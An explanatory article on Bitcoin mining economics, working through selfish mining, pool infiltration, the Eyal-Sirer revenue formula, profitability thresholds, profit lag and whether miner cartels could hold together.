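# Mining cartels in Bitcoin: coordinated block withholding and the stability of miner coalitions

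## How Bitcoin mining and pools work, and what it means to withhold a block

Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank. Users send payments over a peer-to-peer network, where thousands of computers (nodes) each keep a copy of the same public ledger, the blockchain. Miners add recent transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks, each of which also contains a reference to the previous block. The miner who produces a block collects newly issued bitcoins plus the fees users attached to its transactions, currently a little over 3.125 bitcoins in total.

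Bitcoin's design assumes that miners publish a block as soon as they find it. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2022) point out in *Block withholding resilience* that the incentives do not fully support this assumption. A withholding cartel is a group of miners, or of the pools they form, that agrees to keep blocks from others to earn more. Whether such a group could profit and stay together depends on the rules of mining and on how pools pay their members.

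### Proof of work

A miner produces a block by making many guesses. The miner runs the block's header, an 80-byte summary, through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the number is below a target, the block is valid. Otherwise, the miner changes a spare field in the header and tries again. Anyone can check a finished block with one calculation, so a valid block serves as proof of work.

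*Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) gives the chance that one hash succeeds as 1/(2³² × D), where D is the difficulty, which rises as the target gets smaller. Each try is independent, so a miner who has searched for three months without finding a block is no closer to one than on the first day. A miner's chance of finding the next block equals its fraction of all the computation on the network, called its hash power share, α. The network produces about 144 blocks a day, so a pool with α = 0.2 finds about 29 of them on average.

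### Which chain counts

Sometimes two miners find blocks at nearly the same moment, both built on the same predecessor, and the ledger forks into two branches. Nodes follow the branch that took the most work to build. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, refers to the "longest chain", and the phrase is still used. According to Harding's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details*, the switch from counting blocks to adding up work happened in July 2010. The two rules nearly always pick the same branch, because difficulty stays constant for weeks at a time.

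When two branches are equally long, nodes usually keep the block they saw first, according to *Block Chain*, a guide on Bitcoin's developer site. Miners then build on whichever block reached them first, until somebody finds another block and one branch becomes longer. The block on the losing branch becomes stale. It is valid, and mining it used electricity, but it drops out of the main chain and earns nothing. If one of the two branches belongs to a withholding group, the tie fraction, γ, is the fraction of honest hash power that builds on the group's block. A group with fast connections may have a high γ.

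Accidental forks are rare because a block spreads in seconds, while the next one takes ten minutes on average. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, put the rate at about one fork in every 60 blocks. Courtois and Bahack (2014), in *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency*, found that stale blocks peaked at 1.77 percent of the total in one stretch of 10,000 blocks and had fallen to 0.91 percent by the time they wrote. Developers have since built faster ways of relaying blocks, so these figures don't describe Bitcoin today.

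The ten-minute average comes from the difficulty adjustment. Every 2,016 blocks, nodes work out how long that batch took and reset the difficulty:

new difficulty = old difficulty × 20,160 / T

Here T is the time in minutes, and 20,160 minutes is two weeks. If the batch took 16 days, difficulty falls by 12.5 percent. A single adjustment can change difficulty by at most a factor of four in either direction. The formula counts only blocks in the main chain, which Grunspan and Pérez-Marco identify as its weakness. Hash power used on stale or hidden blocks affects the formula as if it had been switched off, so withholding makes the puzzle easier for everyone in the next period. Much of the argument about when withholding is profitable depends on this drop in difficulty.

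### Why miners join pools

Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard (2025), in *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools*, consider a miner who buys 800 specialised machines for about €800,000. These provide 0.005 percent of the network's hash power and find an average of about 0.22 blocks a month, or one every four and a half months. The number of blocks found follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for rare, independent events), so the miner has roughly a 7 percent chance of going a whole year without finding a block while still paying for electricity every month.

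Pooling removes most of this risk. Rosenfeld shows that when a miner supplies a fraction q of a pool's hash power, the variance of their income falls to q times what it would be if they mined alone, while the average stays the same apart from the pool's fee. If the owner of the 800 machines joins a pool with a tenth of the network's hash power, q is 0.0005, and the standard deviation of a year's income drops from about 62 percent of the average to about 1.4 percent.

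The pool's operator has to know how much work each member did, but members find blocks too rarely for blocks to measure it. So the operator sets a second, easier target and asks members to submit every hash that beats it. These partial solutions are called shares. Bitcoin Optech, a technical reference site, gives a toy example: if 1 percent of hashes qualify as blocks and the pool accepts the best 10 percent as shares, then one share in ten is also a block, and each share represents a tenth of a block's work. Real pools use far easier shares, but the logic is the same. A member cannot fake shares, because the only way to find them is to do the work that would find blocks.

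A pool member who finds a winning share cannot keep the reward for it. The block header commits to a payment to the pool, so changing the payee changes the header and invalidates the solution. The member can, however, discard the winning share and still be paid for all the others.

The operator also writes the block template, the draft block that members work on. Under the original version of Stratum, the usual protocol between pools and mining machines, members receive only what they need to build a header, so they cannot inspect the transactions, as the developer guide *Mining* explains. They can see which earlier block the template extends, but Bitcoin Optech notes that few check this against their own nodes. An operator could therefore put a whole pool to work on a secret chain, and most members would probably not notice. The newer Stratum v2 can let members choose their own transactions.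 Some pools, called proxy pools, pass on another pool's templates under their own name, so there may be fewer people writing templates than there are pools.

### Who bears the luck

In a pay-per-share (PPS) pool, the operator buys every share on arrival, whether or not the pool ever finds a block. Doger and Ulukus (2026), in *All-out Attack*, write the price as:

pay per share = block reward × (share difficulty / block difficulty)

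If the block reward is 3.125 bitcoins and a share is a hundredth as hard to find as a block, each share earns 0.03125 bitcoins before fees. A share that is also a full block earns the same amount, and the operator keeps the block. Full pay-per-share (FPPS) adds an allowance for transaction fees based on their recent average.

Members of such a pool have steady incomes because the operator has taken over their luck. A pool with 1 percent of the network should find 1.44 blocks a day, yet on about one day in four it will find none, and it owes its members the usual amount anyway. Rosenfeld calculates the reserve an operator needs to keep the risk of eventual bankruptcy below δ, given a block reward B and a fee f:

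reserve = B × ln(1/δ) / (2f)

At a block reward of 3.125 bitcoins, a pool that charges a 2 percent fee needs a reserve of about 540 bitcoins to keep its risk of ruin to one in a thousand, and halving the fee doubles the reserve it needs.

The main alternative, pay-per-last-N-shares (PPLNS), pays out only when the pool finds a block, and splits the reward over the most recent N shares. Members therefore share the effects of good and bad luck in finding blocks. These pools need smaller reserves and charge lower fees, according to *Power Adjusting Games Under Block-Dependent Pool Payout Schemes* (2026).

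The share of Bitcoin's hash power that runs on per-share pay is unclear, but it appears to be higher than the 25 to 35 percent that *APoW* (2026) estimates. That estimate is meant to include pools where per-share pay is only one option. Doger and Ulukus list Foundry USA, with 25 to 28 percent of the network, as using FPPS, and F2Pool, with 12 to 14 percent, as using PPS variants. Those two pools alone exceed the estimate. AntPool and ViaBTC, with about 30 percent between them, let members choose between per-share pay and PPLNS.

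### Three things a cartel might do

A cartel could hide its blocks from the whole network, a strategy called selfish mining. Suppose it finds two blocks in a row and publishes neither. When an outsider publishes a rival to the first block, the cartel releases both of its own. Because the cartel's branch is longer, the outsider's block goes stale and earns nothing. The strategy is risky when the cartel has only one hidden block, which may lose the race to a rival. Bitcoin Optech's *Selfish mining* traces the first public description of the strategy to 2010, and the name comes from Eyal and Sirer's paper.

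A cartel could instead attack a single rival pool. In this attack, called pool infiltration, cartel members join the pool as ordinary miners, submit shares, collect pay and discard any full block they find. *The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) studies the case in which one pool sends some of its own miners into another. The payout scheme determines who bears the loss. If infiltrators make up 5 percent of the hash power in a PPLNS pool, every member's pay falls by 5 percent. In a PPS pool, members' pay is unaffected and the operator bears the whole loss. With a 2 percent fee, the operator loses 3 percent of the value of every share bought, according to Rosenfeld's formula. The infiltrators' own gain is harder to determine and depends on the difficulty adjustment.

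A cartel with more than half of all hash power doesn't need to keep its blocks secret. Its members can publish each block as soon as they find it and refuse to build on anyone else's. Courtois and Bahack call this the "mining cartel attack". If the cartel has 60 percent, its branch gains on average six blocks for every four that outsiders add to theirs, so its branch eventually wins and all the outsiders' blocks go stale. After difficulty adjusts, the cartel collects the entire reward with 60 percent of the hash power. Eyal and Sirer add that such a group has no reason to admit new members. A cartel with 40 percent that tried this would usually fall behind the outsiders' chain and lose its own blocks.

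The literature uses "block withholding" for two different strategies, which causes a lot of confusion. Rosenfeld used it in 2011 for a pool member holding back full solutions from the pool, either permanently or temporarily. Eyal and Sirer kept that meaning and stressed that their own strategy, selfish mining, was unrelated. But *ZeroBlock* (Solat and Potop-Butucaru, 2016) treats "selfish mining" and "block-withholding attack" as synonyms, and Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also mean hiding blocks from the network. Doger and Ulukus (2026) use the pool sense. A claim that "block withholding is unprofitable below a third of the hash power" might therefore be right about selfish mining but not apply to pools. The safer names are "selfish mining" for hiding blocks from everyone and "pool infiltration" for discarding them inside a rival pool.

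### Agreements without a court

Three ideas from game theory help in judging whether a cartel could last. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, two bakers on the same street each earn 100 a day if both charge high prices. If only one cuts prices, that baker earns 130 and the other earns 40. If both cut, each earns 70. Although both would earn more by keeping prices high, the only equilibrium is for both to cut, because in every other case at least one baker would earn more by switching.

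A coalition is a group of players who act together and can share what they earn. For example, three musicians could each play alone, in pairs or as a trio. Each of these coalitions has a value, which is the fee it can earn. Suppose a soloist earns 20, any pair earns 70 and the trio earns 120.

The core is the set of ways to divide the trio's 120 so that no musician or pair could earn more by leaving. An equal split of 40 each is in the core, because any two musicians have 80 between them and would get only 70 by leaving. A split of 60, 30 and 30 is not, because the two musicians on 30 have 60 between them and could get 70 by leaving. The core would be empty if a pair could earn 90, because the two lowest-paid musicians never have more than 80 between them and would always earn more as a duo.

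A cartel can be unstable even if every member earns more inside it than outside, a condition economists call individual rationality. The bakers would each earn 100 by agreeing to keep prices high, compared with 70 without the agreement, but each could earn an extra 30 by breaking it. Firms with a lawful contract can sue a partner who does that. A miner cannot expect a court to enforce a promise to withhold blocks, and in an open pool may know a partner only as an account with a payment address.

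The agreement therefore has to enforce itself. No member should gain by cheating while the others keep their word, and no subgroup should gain by leaving together. A deal can meet either condition without meeting the other. Repeated dealing can deter cheating. If a price cut today means low prices on the whole street from then on, the baker gains 30 once and loses 30 every day afterwards. That threat works because each baker can see the other's prices, whereas in a withholding cartel, a partner who has secretly found a block looks the same as one who has found nothing.

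## How a cartel gains by keeping its blocks secret

In December 2010, users of a Bitcoin forum discussed a plan they called the "mining cartel attack". A group of miners would keep its new blocks secret, mine on top of them, and release blocks only when outsiders found some of their own. (Courtois and Bahack's majority attack of the same name is a different plan.) Eyal and Sirer credit the discussion mainly to the users btchris, ByteCoin, mtgox and RHorning. Somebody had written a simulation, but nobody worked out the mathematics.

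The developer Gavin Andresen thought the plan would fail, and on December 14 he posted three objections.

Andresen (2010) first questioned how the simulator handled ties. It assumed that whenever outsiders found a block to rival the cartel's hidden one, the cartel would get its own block to everyone else first. Andresen doubted that a cartel could win that race consistently, because a typical node had eight random connections to different parts of the internet and the cartel would need to control enough of them.

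Andresen meant the next objection to prove that the simulation was wrong. The simulation had apparently given a cartel 59 percent of the blocks. He imagined two cartels, each with half the hash power and both following the plan, and pointed out that they couldn't both get 59 percent.

Finally, Andresen argued that waiting is risky. While a cartel hides a block and works on the next one, an outsider may announce a rival to the hidden block. If the rival wins, the cartel loses the payment for its block and the time it spent building on it. He concluded that "there is never an advantage to holding back blocks" unless the cartel could spread its blocks faster than the whole rest of the network.

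The argument about two cartels is correct arithmetic, but it doesn't refute the simulation. A withholding group gains by making honest miners waste their work. If two cartels hold all the hash power, there are no honest miners left, and by symmetry each cartel averages half the blocks. One cartel could still get 59 percent against honest outsiders. (What happens when several groups withhold at once is a separate problem.)

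A group that hides a block risks losing it. Suppose the group has a share α of the hash power and gets no help from outsiders in a tie. It loses the block if outsiders find the next two, which happens with probability (1 − α)², or 64 percent for a group with a fifth of the hash power and 36 percent for one with two fifths. But Andresen counted only the cartel's losses. Outsiders lose blocks too, and once difficulty has adjusted, a miner's income depends on its share of the blocks that survive. Eyal and Sirer showed in 2013 that a group with more than a third of the hash power comes out ahead even if it loses every race to announce a block. Andresen was therefore wrong to say "never", although his point about network speed matters a great deal for groups below a third.

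Eyal and Sirer's strategy also wastes more of the outsiders' work than the forum's 2010 plan, in which the cartel released two blocks for every one that outsiders published. If a cartel had six hidden blocks and found no more, it could make three of the outsiders' blocks worthless under the forum's plan and five under Eyal and Sirer's rules.

### The strategy, state by state

In the model, the withholding group controls a share α < 1/2 of the hash power and acts as a single miner. Everyone else mines honestly. Blocks travel instantly, except that the model has a separate rule for ties. The group chooses its actions based on its lead, the number of blocks by which its private branch is ahead of the public chain.

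When the group has a **lead of 0**, everybody is working on top of the same block. If outsiders find the next block, they earn its reward and the group starts mining on top of it, as any honest miner would. If the group finds it, the group keeps it secret and has a lead of 1.

The group risks losing its hidden block only when its lead is 1. If it finds the next block, its lead grows to 2 and the risk ends. If outsiders find the next block, the group immediately publishes its hidden block and hopes to win the tie.

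**Tie.** Two public branches are now equally long. The group works on its own, along with a fraction γ of the honest hash power, while the rest of the honest miners work on the rival. The next block settles the matter:

- With probability α, the group finds it. The group publishes it at once and earns two blocks.
- With probability γ(1 − α), an outsider finds it on top of the group's block. Each side earns one.
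- With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), an outsider finds it on top of the rival. The outsiders earn two blocks and the group earns nothing.

If the group is two blocks ahead and finds another, it hides that one as well. If outsiders find the next block instead, their chain is only one block shorter than the group's, so the group publishes both hidden blocks. The outsiders' block goes stale, the group earns the rewards for both of its blocks, and its lead returns to 0.

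**When the lead is 3 or more**, the group releases its oldest hidden block each time outsiders find one, and the lead shrinks by one. The outsiders are working on a branch that will lose, because the group still has enough hidden blocks to overtake it. A group with less than half the hash power can't stay ahead forever, so the lead eventually drops to 2 and the group collects its rewards as described above.

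Eyal and Sirer's 2013 text contains two misprints. It gives the probability γ(1 − α) for each of the two tie outcomes in which outsiders find the block, and in one place it defines γ as the fraction that chooses the rival block. The 2018 version has the probabilities given here.

### From the states to a revenue formula

To work out what the strategy earns, start with how often the group is in each state. Call these fractions p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on for the leads, and pₜ for the tie. The group can reach a lead of 1 only by finding a block at a lead of 0, and it can reach a tie only from a lead of 1. This gives:

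p₁ = αp₀ and pₜ = (1 − α)p₁

In the long run, the group must climb from a lead of 1 to a lead of 2 as often as it comes back down from 2. The same goes for each higher step, so every lead is less common than the one below it by a constant factor:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ × α/(1 − α), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Next, multiply each state's frequency by the chance of each payout and the number of blocks paid. Every term contains p₁, so it can be left out. The group's earnings are then the sum of:

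- 2α(1 − α), from ties in which it finds the deciding block
- γ(1 − α)², from ties in which an outsider extends its block
- 2α, from cashing in a lead of 2
- α²/(1 − 2α), from blocks it releases at higher leads

The outsiders earn (1 − α)/α from blocks found at a lead of 0 and (2 − γ)(1 − α)² from ties. Relative revenue, R, is the group's total divided by the total for both sides. Multiplying top and bottom by α(1 − 2α) and tidying up gives Eyal and Sirer's formula:

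R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

The tie fraction γ appears only in the numerator because it affects how the blocks are divided but not how many there are. Every tie ends with two blocks in the main chain, whoever wins it.

Withholding beats honest mining when R is greater than α. Most of that inequality cancels, leaving:

(1 − α)² × [3α − 1 + γ(1 − 2α)] > 0

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. Solving for α gives the profitability threshold:

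α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

A group that loses every tie (γ = 0) needs more than a third of the hash power to profit from withholding blocks. If half the honest miners build on the group's block during a tie, the threshold falls to a quarter. If they all do, there is no minimum, because hiding a single block no longer carries any risk.

The formula gives these relative revenues:

| Group's hash power | γ = 0 | γ = ½ | γ = 1 |
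|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| 45% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 70.9% |

A group with 20 or 30 percent of the hash power needs other miners' help with ties to turn a loss into a profit, while a larger group profits without that help and earns more with it. Near the top of the range, revenue rises much faster than size. At γ = 0, going from 40 to 45 percent of the hash power adds almost 17 percentage points to the group's share of revenue. This makes new members valuable to the group and affects who would want to join.

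Eyal and Sirer checked the formula against a simulation of 1,000 equal miners, and the results agreed. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it barely tests the assumptions, because the simulation, like the formula, treated blocks as travelling instantly and set γ by hand. In *we can all relax now*, posted to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, kjj (2013) complained that the model had no delays and gave the attacker a view of the entire network.

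The second complaint doesn't affect the one-third figure, which already assumes that the group loses every tie, but accounting for the first raises it slightly. A post on the developer forum Delving Bitcoin, *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, describes a simulation that runs in one-millisecond steps and delays when other miners see each block. In a sample run of 100 simulated days, a miner with 40 percent of the hash power withheld blocks against four honest miners and ended up with 46.9 percent of the blocks, a little under the formula's 48.4 percent. Withholding became profitable at between 36 and 37 percent of the hash power. Presumably the delay hurts the group because outsiders can find another block before the group's release reaches them.

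### Two pools that lose alone and gain together

Take γ = 0, the worst case for the group, and a pool with 20 percent of the hash power. If it withholds alone:

R = 0.0944 / 0.728 ≈ 13.0 percent

It has thrown away about a third of its income. Now suppose that a second 20 percent pool joins it and the two act as one group with α = 0.4:

R = 0.1664 / 0.344 ≈ 48.4 percent

The honest miners, with 60 percent of the hash power, get the other 51.6 percent. Doubling the group's size has nearly quadrupled its revenue.

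The main reason is that a bigger group gets safely ahead more often. The lone pool has a lead of 2 or more about 5 percent of the time, and the pair has one about 33 percent of the time. It helps to count blocks as well. Of every 100 blocks that anyone finds:

| | Group finds | Group keeps | Outsiders find | Outsiders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 20% | 20 | 11.0 | 80 | 74.0 |
| Two pools as one group of 40% | 40 | 34.1 | 60 | 36.4 |

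The lone pool loses nearly half its blocks and does little damage to other miners. The pair loses about 15 percent of its blocks, while the outsiders lose almost 40 percent of theirs.

Even the successful pair ends up with 34 blocks instead of the 40 it would have had by publishing. It profits only after the difficulty adjustment returns the main chain to about 144 blocks a day. The pair then collects about 70 of them, compared with 58 under honest mining. At 3.125 bitcoins each, the difference is worth almost 38 bitcoins a day before fees. An equal split would give each pool 24.2 percent of the blocks, although the two might well disagree about how to divide the gain.

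All of this depends on the two pools acting as a single miner. Eyal and Sirer assume a central coordinator, which is reasonable within one pool because the operator writes the templates. Two separate companies would have to send each other every secret block as soon as they found it. Until the second pool hears about the first pool's block, it keeps mining on the previous block, and any block it finds competes with its partner's. A one-second lag is minor, since blocks are 600 seconds apart on average at normal difficulty. A partner who takes several minutes, or keeps some blocks back, is a much bigger problem. If the pools share nothing, they are two 20 percent pools building separate private branches, and the 48.4 percent figure for a 40 percent group doesn't apply to either of them or to the pair.

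The cartel's pools also need to release blocks by the same rule. If they have two hidden blocks and outsiders find one, they must publish both immediately. If one pool publishes only the first, it turns a certain win into a tie, at least until its partner publishes the second.

### What decides a tie

The tie fraction depends on how blocks spread and on what honest miners do when they see two competing blocks. Nodes normally keep the block they saw first, so a withholding group seems to be at a disadvantage, because it publishes only after hearing about the rival block, which is already spreading.

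Eyal and Sirer answered Andresen's doubts about the race by arguing that the group could fill the network with fake participants, which would be ordinary nodes with no mining hardware, placed close to as many honest miners as possible. When an outsider's block reached one of these nodes, the node would not relay it and would spread the group's hidden block instead. The outsider's block would still get through by other routes, but more slowly. With enough such nodes, they argued, γ could get close to 1.

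They didn't measure how well this would work, and their wording became more cautious. In the 2013 paper, they argued that γ is close to 1 under Bitcoin's rules, so a group of almost any size could profit. In the 2018 version, they made only the much more defensible claim that the rules don't guarantee a low γ, so the threshold may be as low as zero.

There is also a limit on γ that no number of fake nodes can remove. Whoever finds the rival block sees it first and will work on it, as Bitcoin Magazine pointed out in its 2013 coverage of the paper. If one pool has a fifth of the honest hash power and finds the rival, γ can't exceed 0.8 in that tie. More generally, if the honest pools' shares of the honest hash power are s₁, s₂ and so on, then a pool with share sᵢ finds the rival with probability sᵢ and keeps its own machines on it. On average:

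γ ≤ 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Three equal honest pools would cap γ at two thirds. At that value the threshold formula gives 20 percent, so a smaller group couldn't profit from this strategy, however well connected it was. Concentration among the honest pools therefore gives them some protection against a well-connected group.

Eyal and Sirer proposed changing the rule for ties. A miner who learned of two equally long branches would relay both and mine on one chosen at random. About half the honest hash power would then mine on the group's branch, however the group manipulated the network, and the threshold would be 25 percent. Miners could adopt the rule one at a time. If all honest miners would otherwise mine on the group's branch in a tie, and 40 percent of the honest hash power adopted the rule, γ would fall from 1 to 0.8 and the threshold would rise from zero to about 14 percent.

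The change makes Bitcoin safer only if γ would otherwise be above one half. If the group would lose nearly every tie under the first-seen rule, random choice helps it by lowering the threshold from 33 percent to 25 percent. Eyal and Sirer gave arguments about the value of γ but did not measure it. The change has another drawback, which appears only when the group uses better strategies than theirs.

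### The best a single group can do

Eyal and Sirer showed that one strategy is profitable for groups above a certain size. Their result does not rule out a better strategy that is profitable for smaller groups. For instance, under their strategy the group gives up as soon as it loses a tie, even though it is only one block behind and might still catch up.

Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, listed the situations a withholding group could be in and the moves open to it, then used an algorithm to find a policy whose revenue was as close to the maximum as they liked. The same method gives an upper limit on what any policy could earn, and therefore a share of hash power below which no policy in the model earns more than honest mining.

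They also found that the threshold disappears when blocks take time to travel, so even a small miner has a reason to deviate occasionally. Delays raised the threshold in the Delving Bitcoin simulation, but that simulation made the miner follow one fixed strategy all the time, whereas an optimal miner can behave honestly until an unusually good opportunity comes along. A threshold of zero means that some gain exists at every size, though it could be too small for anyone to bother with.

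Other researchers looked for mathematical proofs instead of numerical solutions. Kiayias and colleagues, in *Blockchain Mining Games* (2016), proved that honest mining is stable when a miner's share of mining power is below one bound and unstable when it is above another. Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo (2026), in *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining*, give those bounds as 0.308 and 0.455, which leaves a wide gap. The model limited miners to a few simple moves and assumed that all honest miners side with the honest branch in a tie. The upper bound is well above the one third at which Eyal and Sirer had already found a profitable strategy.

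Sakurai and colleagues closed the gap in July 2026. In their model, a miner can release any number of hidden blocks, abandon a branch or keep working on one that has fallen behind. They also split the tie fraction in two, because ties can come about in two ways:

- γ⁺ applies when the honest chain catches up with the withholding miner. The miner already has a block ready to publish, as in Eyal and Sirer's tie.
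- γ⁻ applies when the withholding miner was behind and catches up with the honest chain. Other nodes may have had the honest block for several minutes by then.

Under the first-seen rule, γ⁻ should be close to zero, since hardly any node will still be waiting for the older block. But a well-connected group might have a high γ⁺.

To prove the lower bound, they assign a value to every possible situation and check that no move lets the miner expect more than its fair share. If a computer can find a set of values that passes every check for a given hash power share, honest mining is the best reply at that share and at every smaller one. For the upper bound, they calculate exactly when specific strategies start to earn more than honest mining. One is Eyal and Sirer's. In another, the miner also begins by hiding a block, but keeps mining from one block behind after losing a tie. It usually gives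 up when it is two behind, but continues if the contest has gone on long enough, because more of its own blocks are at stake. In a third, the miner publishes its own first block honestly but tries to overtake the outsiders' first block.

They ran both calculations in exact arithmetic for a million combinations of γ⁻ and γ⁺, and the bounds were never more than 0.00000025 apart. They also proved that raising either tie fraction can only lower the threshold, which let them cover the values in between and determine the threshold to within 0.001 for every possible tie rule.

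For the main cases, their formulas give:

| What happens in ties | γ⁺ | γ⁻ | Eyal and Sirer's strategy pays above | Best strategy pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest miners side against the group | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| Half side with the group, but only if its block was ready first | ½ | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Honest miners always choose at random | ½ | ½ | 25.0% | 23.2% |

When the group loses every tie, the more sophisticated strategy lowers the threshold by only 0.4 percentage points. It helps more when miners break ties at random, because a group that has fallen behind gets a second chance. If the group manages to match a block that honest miners have had for minutes, half of them will abandon it. The threshold is therefore about 23.2 percent, not the 25 percent that Eyal and Sirer hoped for. A rule that chose at random only between blocks arriving at nearly the same time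 would avoid most of this problem.

Ordinary stale blocks lower these figures slightly. If a fraction s of the outsiders' blocks go stale by accident and none of the group's do, Sakurai and colleagues show that a threshold of α* becomes:

(1 − s)α* / (1 − sα*)

A commenter on the thread *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* counted 22 stale blocks out of 39,240 over nine months. That stale rate changes the 32.9 percent threshold by about a hundredth of a percentage point. At the highest rate Courtois and Bahack recorded, 1.77 percent, the threshold would still fall only to about 32.5 percent.

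The paper also shows that, below the threshold, a miner can't earn more than its fair share by withholding blocks with some of its machines and mining honestly with the rest.

However, the result concerns miners who deviate one at a time. If every pool is below the threshold, none of them gains by withholding while the others stay honest, so honest mining is a Nash equilibrium. Five pools with 20 percent each are well below the threshold when γ⁺ and γ⁻ are both zero. Yet any two of them could raise their combined share of revenue from 40 to 48.4 percent by withholding together. A cartel that shares its blocks instantly can profit when its members' combined hash power exceeds the threshold, even if every member is far too small to profit alone.

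## When the gain arrives and what can cancel it

The two 20 percent pools that withhold together gain nothing until difficulty adjusts. Before then, they have a larger share of the main chain's blocks than they would from honest mining, but the chain grows more slowly, so they get about 49 blocks a day into it instead of almost 58.

### Profit per day

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, objected that earlier work had judged withholding by relative revenue, when a business cares about profit per unit of time. A miner's machines run at full capacity whether or not the miner publishes the blocks they find, so withholding costs the same per day as honest mining, and the two can be compared by income per day alone.

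The analysis divides the strategy into attack cycles. A cycle begins when all miners are working on top of the same block and ends when they are all doing so again. For a 40 percent group that loses every tie, a cycle lasts 24.4 minutes on average at normal difficulty. In that time the group finds 0.976 blocks and loses 0.144 of a block in failed ties, which leaves 0.832. The main chain grows by 1.72 blocks, so the group's share is 0.832/1.72, or 48.4 percent. An honest group would have kept all 0.976 blocks, so the attack reduces the group's income by 15 percent even though it raises its share.

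They also prove that before a difficulty adjustment, no withholding strategy can beat honest mining. The group's hash power and the difficulty together determine the average number of blocks it finds per day. It can't collect rewards for more blocks than it finds, and it collects all of those rewards by publishing each block immediately. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) likewise attributes the extra revenue of several withholding groups to the difficulty adjustment.

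The proof assumes that miners earn only from blocks their own machines find. But a pool infiltrator also gets a share of other members' blocks, and *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) shows that some infiltrators can profit from the first day.

After the adjustment, a larger share of the blocks means more money. *Selfish Mining under General Stochastic Rewards* (2025) adds the condition that every block pays the same. If the reward depends on the time since the previous block, as it can with transaction fees, a miner could raise its share and still earn less than it might have.

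### A timeline for the 40 percent group

Suppose the group starts withholding right after a difficulty adjustment. It loses every tie, its members share blocks instantly, nobody adds or removes machines, and the price of bitcoin stays the same. For each block that reaches the main chain, miners now find 1.42 blocks (call this number δ). The first 2,016 blocks therefore take 19.9 days instead of 14, after which difficulty falls by about 30 percent. On average, the miners earn:

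| Blocks per day | Honest mining | Withholding, first 20 days | Withholding, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 57.6 | 49.1 | 69.7 |
| Outsiders | 86.4 | 52.4 | 74.3 |
| Total | 144 | 101.5 | 144 |

By the first difficulty adjustment, the group is 169 blocks behind where it would have been had it mined honestly, or about 527 bitcoins at 3.125 per block. It then gains 12 blocks a day and catches up on day 34. If nothing else changed for a year, it would finish about 4,000 blocks ahead.

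With R as the group's relative revenue, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula for the break-even date is:

break-even time = 14 days × R(δ − 1)/(R − α)

The denominator is the group's long-run gain, so a group that is barely above the profitability threshold waits a long time:

| Group's hash power | Days to break even, γ = 0 | Days to break even, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 103 | 29 |
| 40% | 34 | 25 |
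| 45% | 26 | 24 |

Small groups wait even longer for the gain. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate a wait of about 10 weeks for a group with 10 percent of the hash power if 90 percent of the honest miners build on its block in a tie. For a group with 1 percent of the hash power, they calculate about 100 weeks, even if 99 percent of the honest miners do so.

In *Profit lag and alternate network mining*, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020) later named this delay the profit lag, meaning the time until a strategy is ahead of honest mining for good. They argue that it explains why nobody has used selfish mining on Bitcoin, since no miner would risk weeks of losses in the hope that conditions stay the same.

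That explanation is weak for a large group. Doger and Ulukus find a lag of under eight weeks for a wide range of group sizes and tie fractions, and the 40 percent group's deficit never exceeds three days of its honest income. The lag matters more if margins are thin. A group whose costs exceed 85 percent of its honest income would lose money for the first 20 days, and *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) studies the risk that such a miner runs out of money before difficulty falls. Partners in a cartel would also have to trust each other for a month before seeing any gain.

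### Withholding only part of the time

A group could try to shorten the wait through intermittent selfish mining, which means withholding blocks for one difficulty period and mining honestly in the next. During the honest period, blocks are easier to find and none go to waste.

The 40 percent group would finish its first honest period on day 30 about 69 blocks ahead, when a group that withheld continuously would still be about 50 behind. But honest mining raises difficulty again, and the group has to give up more blocks to lower it. It would be 100 blocks behind by day 50 and would move ahead for good only around day 81. Its long-run gain would be 2.3 blocks a day, compared with 12 for continuous withholding.

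Negy, Rizun and Sirer simulated the intermittent strategy, found it profitable after two periods and concluded that it solved the lag problem. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco replied that they had looked only at the high points. For a group with 10 percent of the hash power and γ = 0.9, the intermittent strategy needs 13 adjustments to get ahead for good, while continuous withholding needs five. The intermittent strategy also has a higher profitability threshold at γ = 0, 36.5 percent of the hash power. Whenever it earns more than honest mining, continuous withholding earns more still.

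Doger and Ulukus also examine an alternating version that withholds for half of every period. Difficulty stays steady after the first adjustment. The 40 percent group would lose only 84 blocks at the start and break even on day 31, three days earlier than by withholding all the time. The continuous strategy would overtake the alternating one within another four days. They conclude that the short-term advantage of alternating is negligible across most group sizes and tie fractions.

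This conclusion depends on Bitcoin's slow difficulty adjustment. The cryptocurrency Monero updates its difficulty frequently, using a moving window of recent blocks. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) points out that an attacker there may earn less for a shorter time, which makes switching back and forth more attractive.

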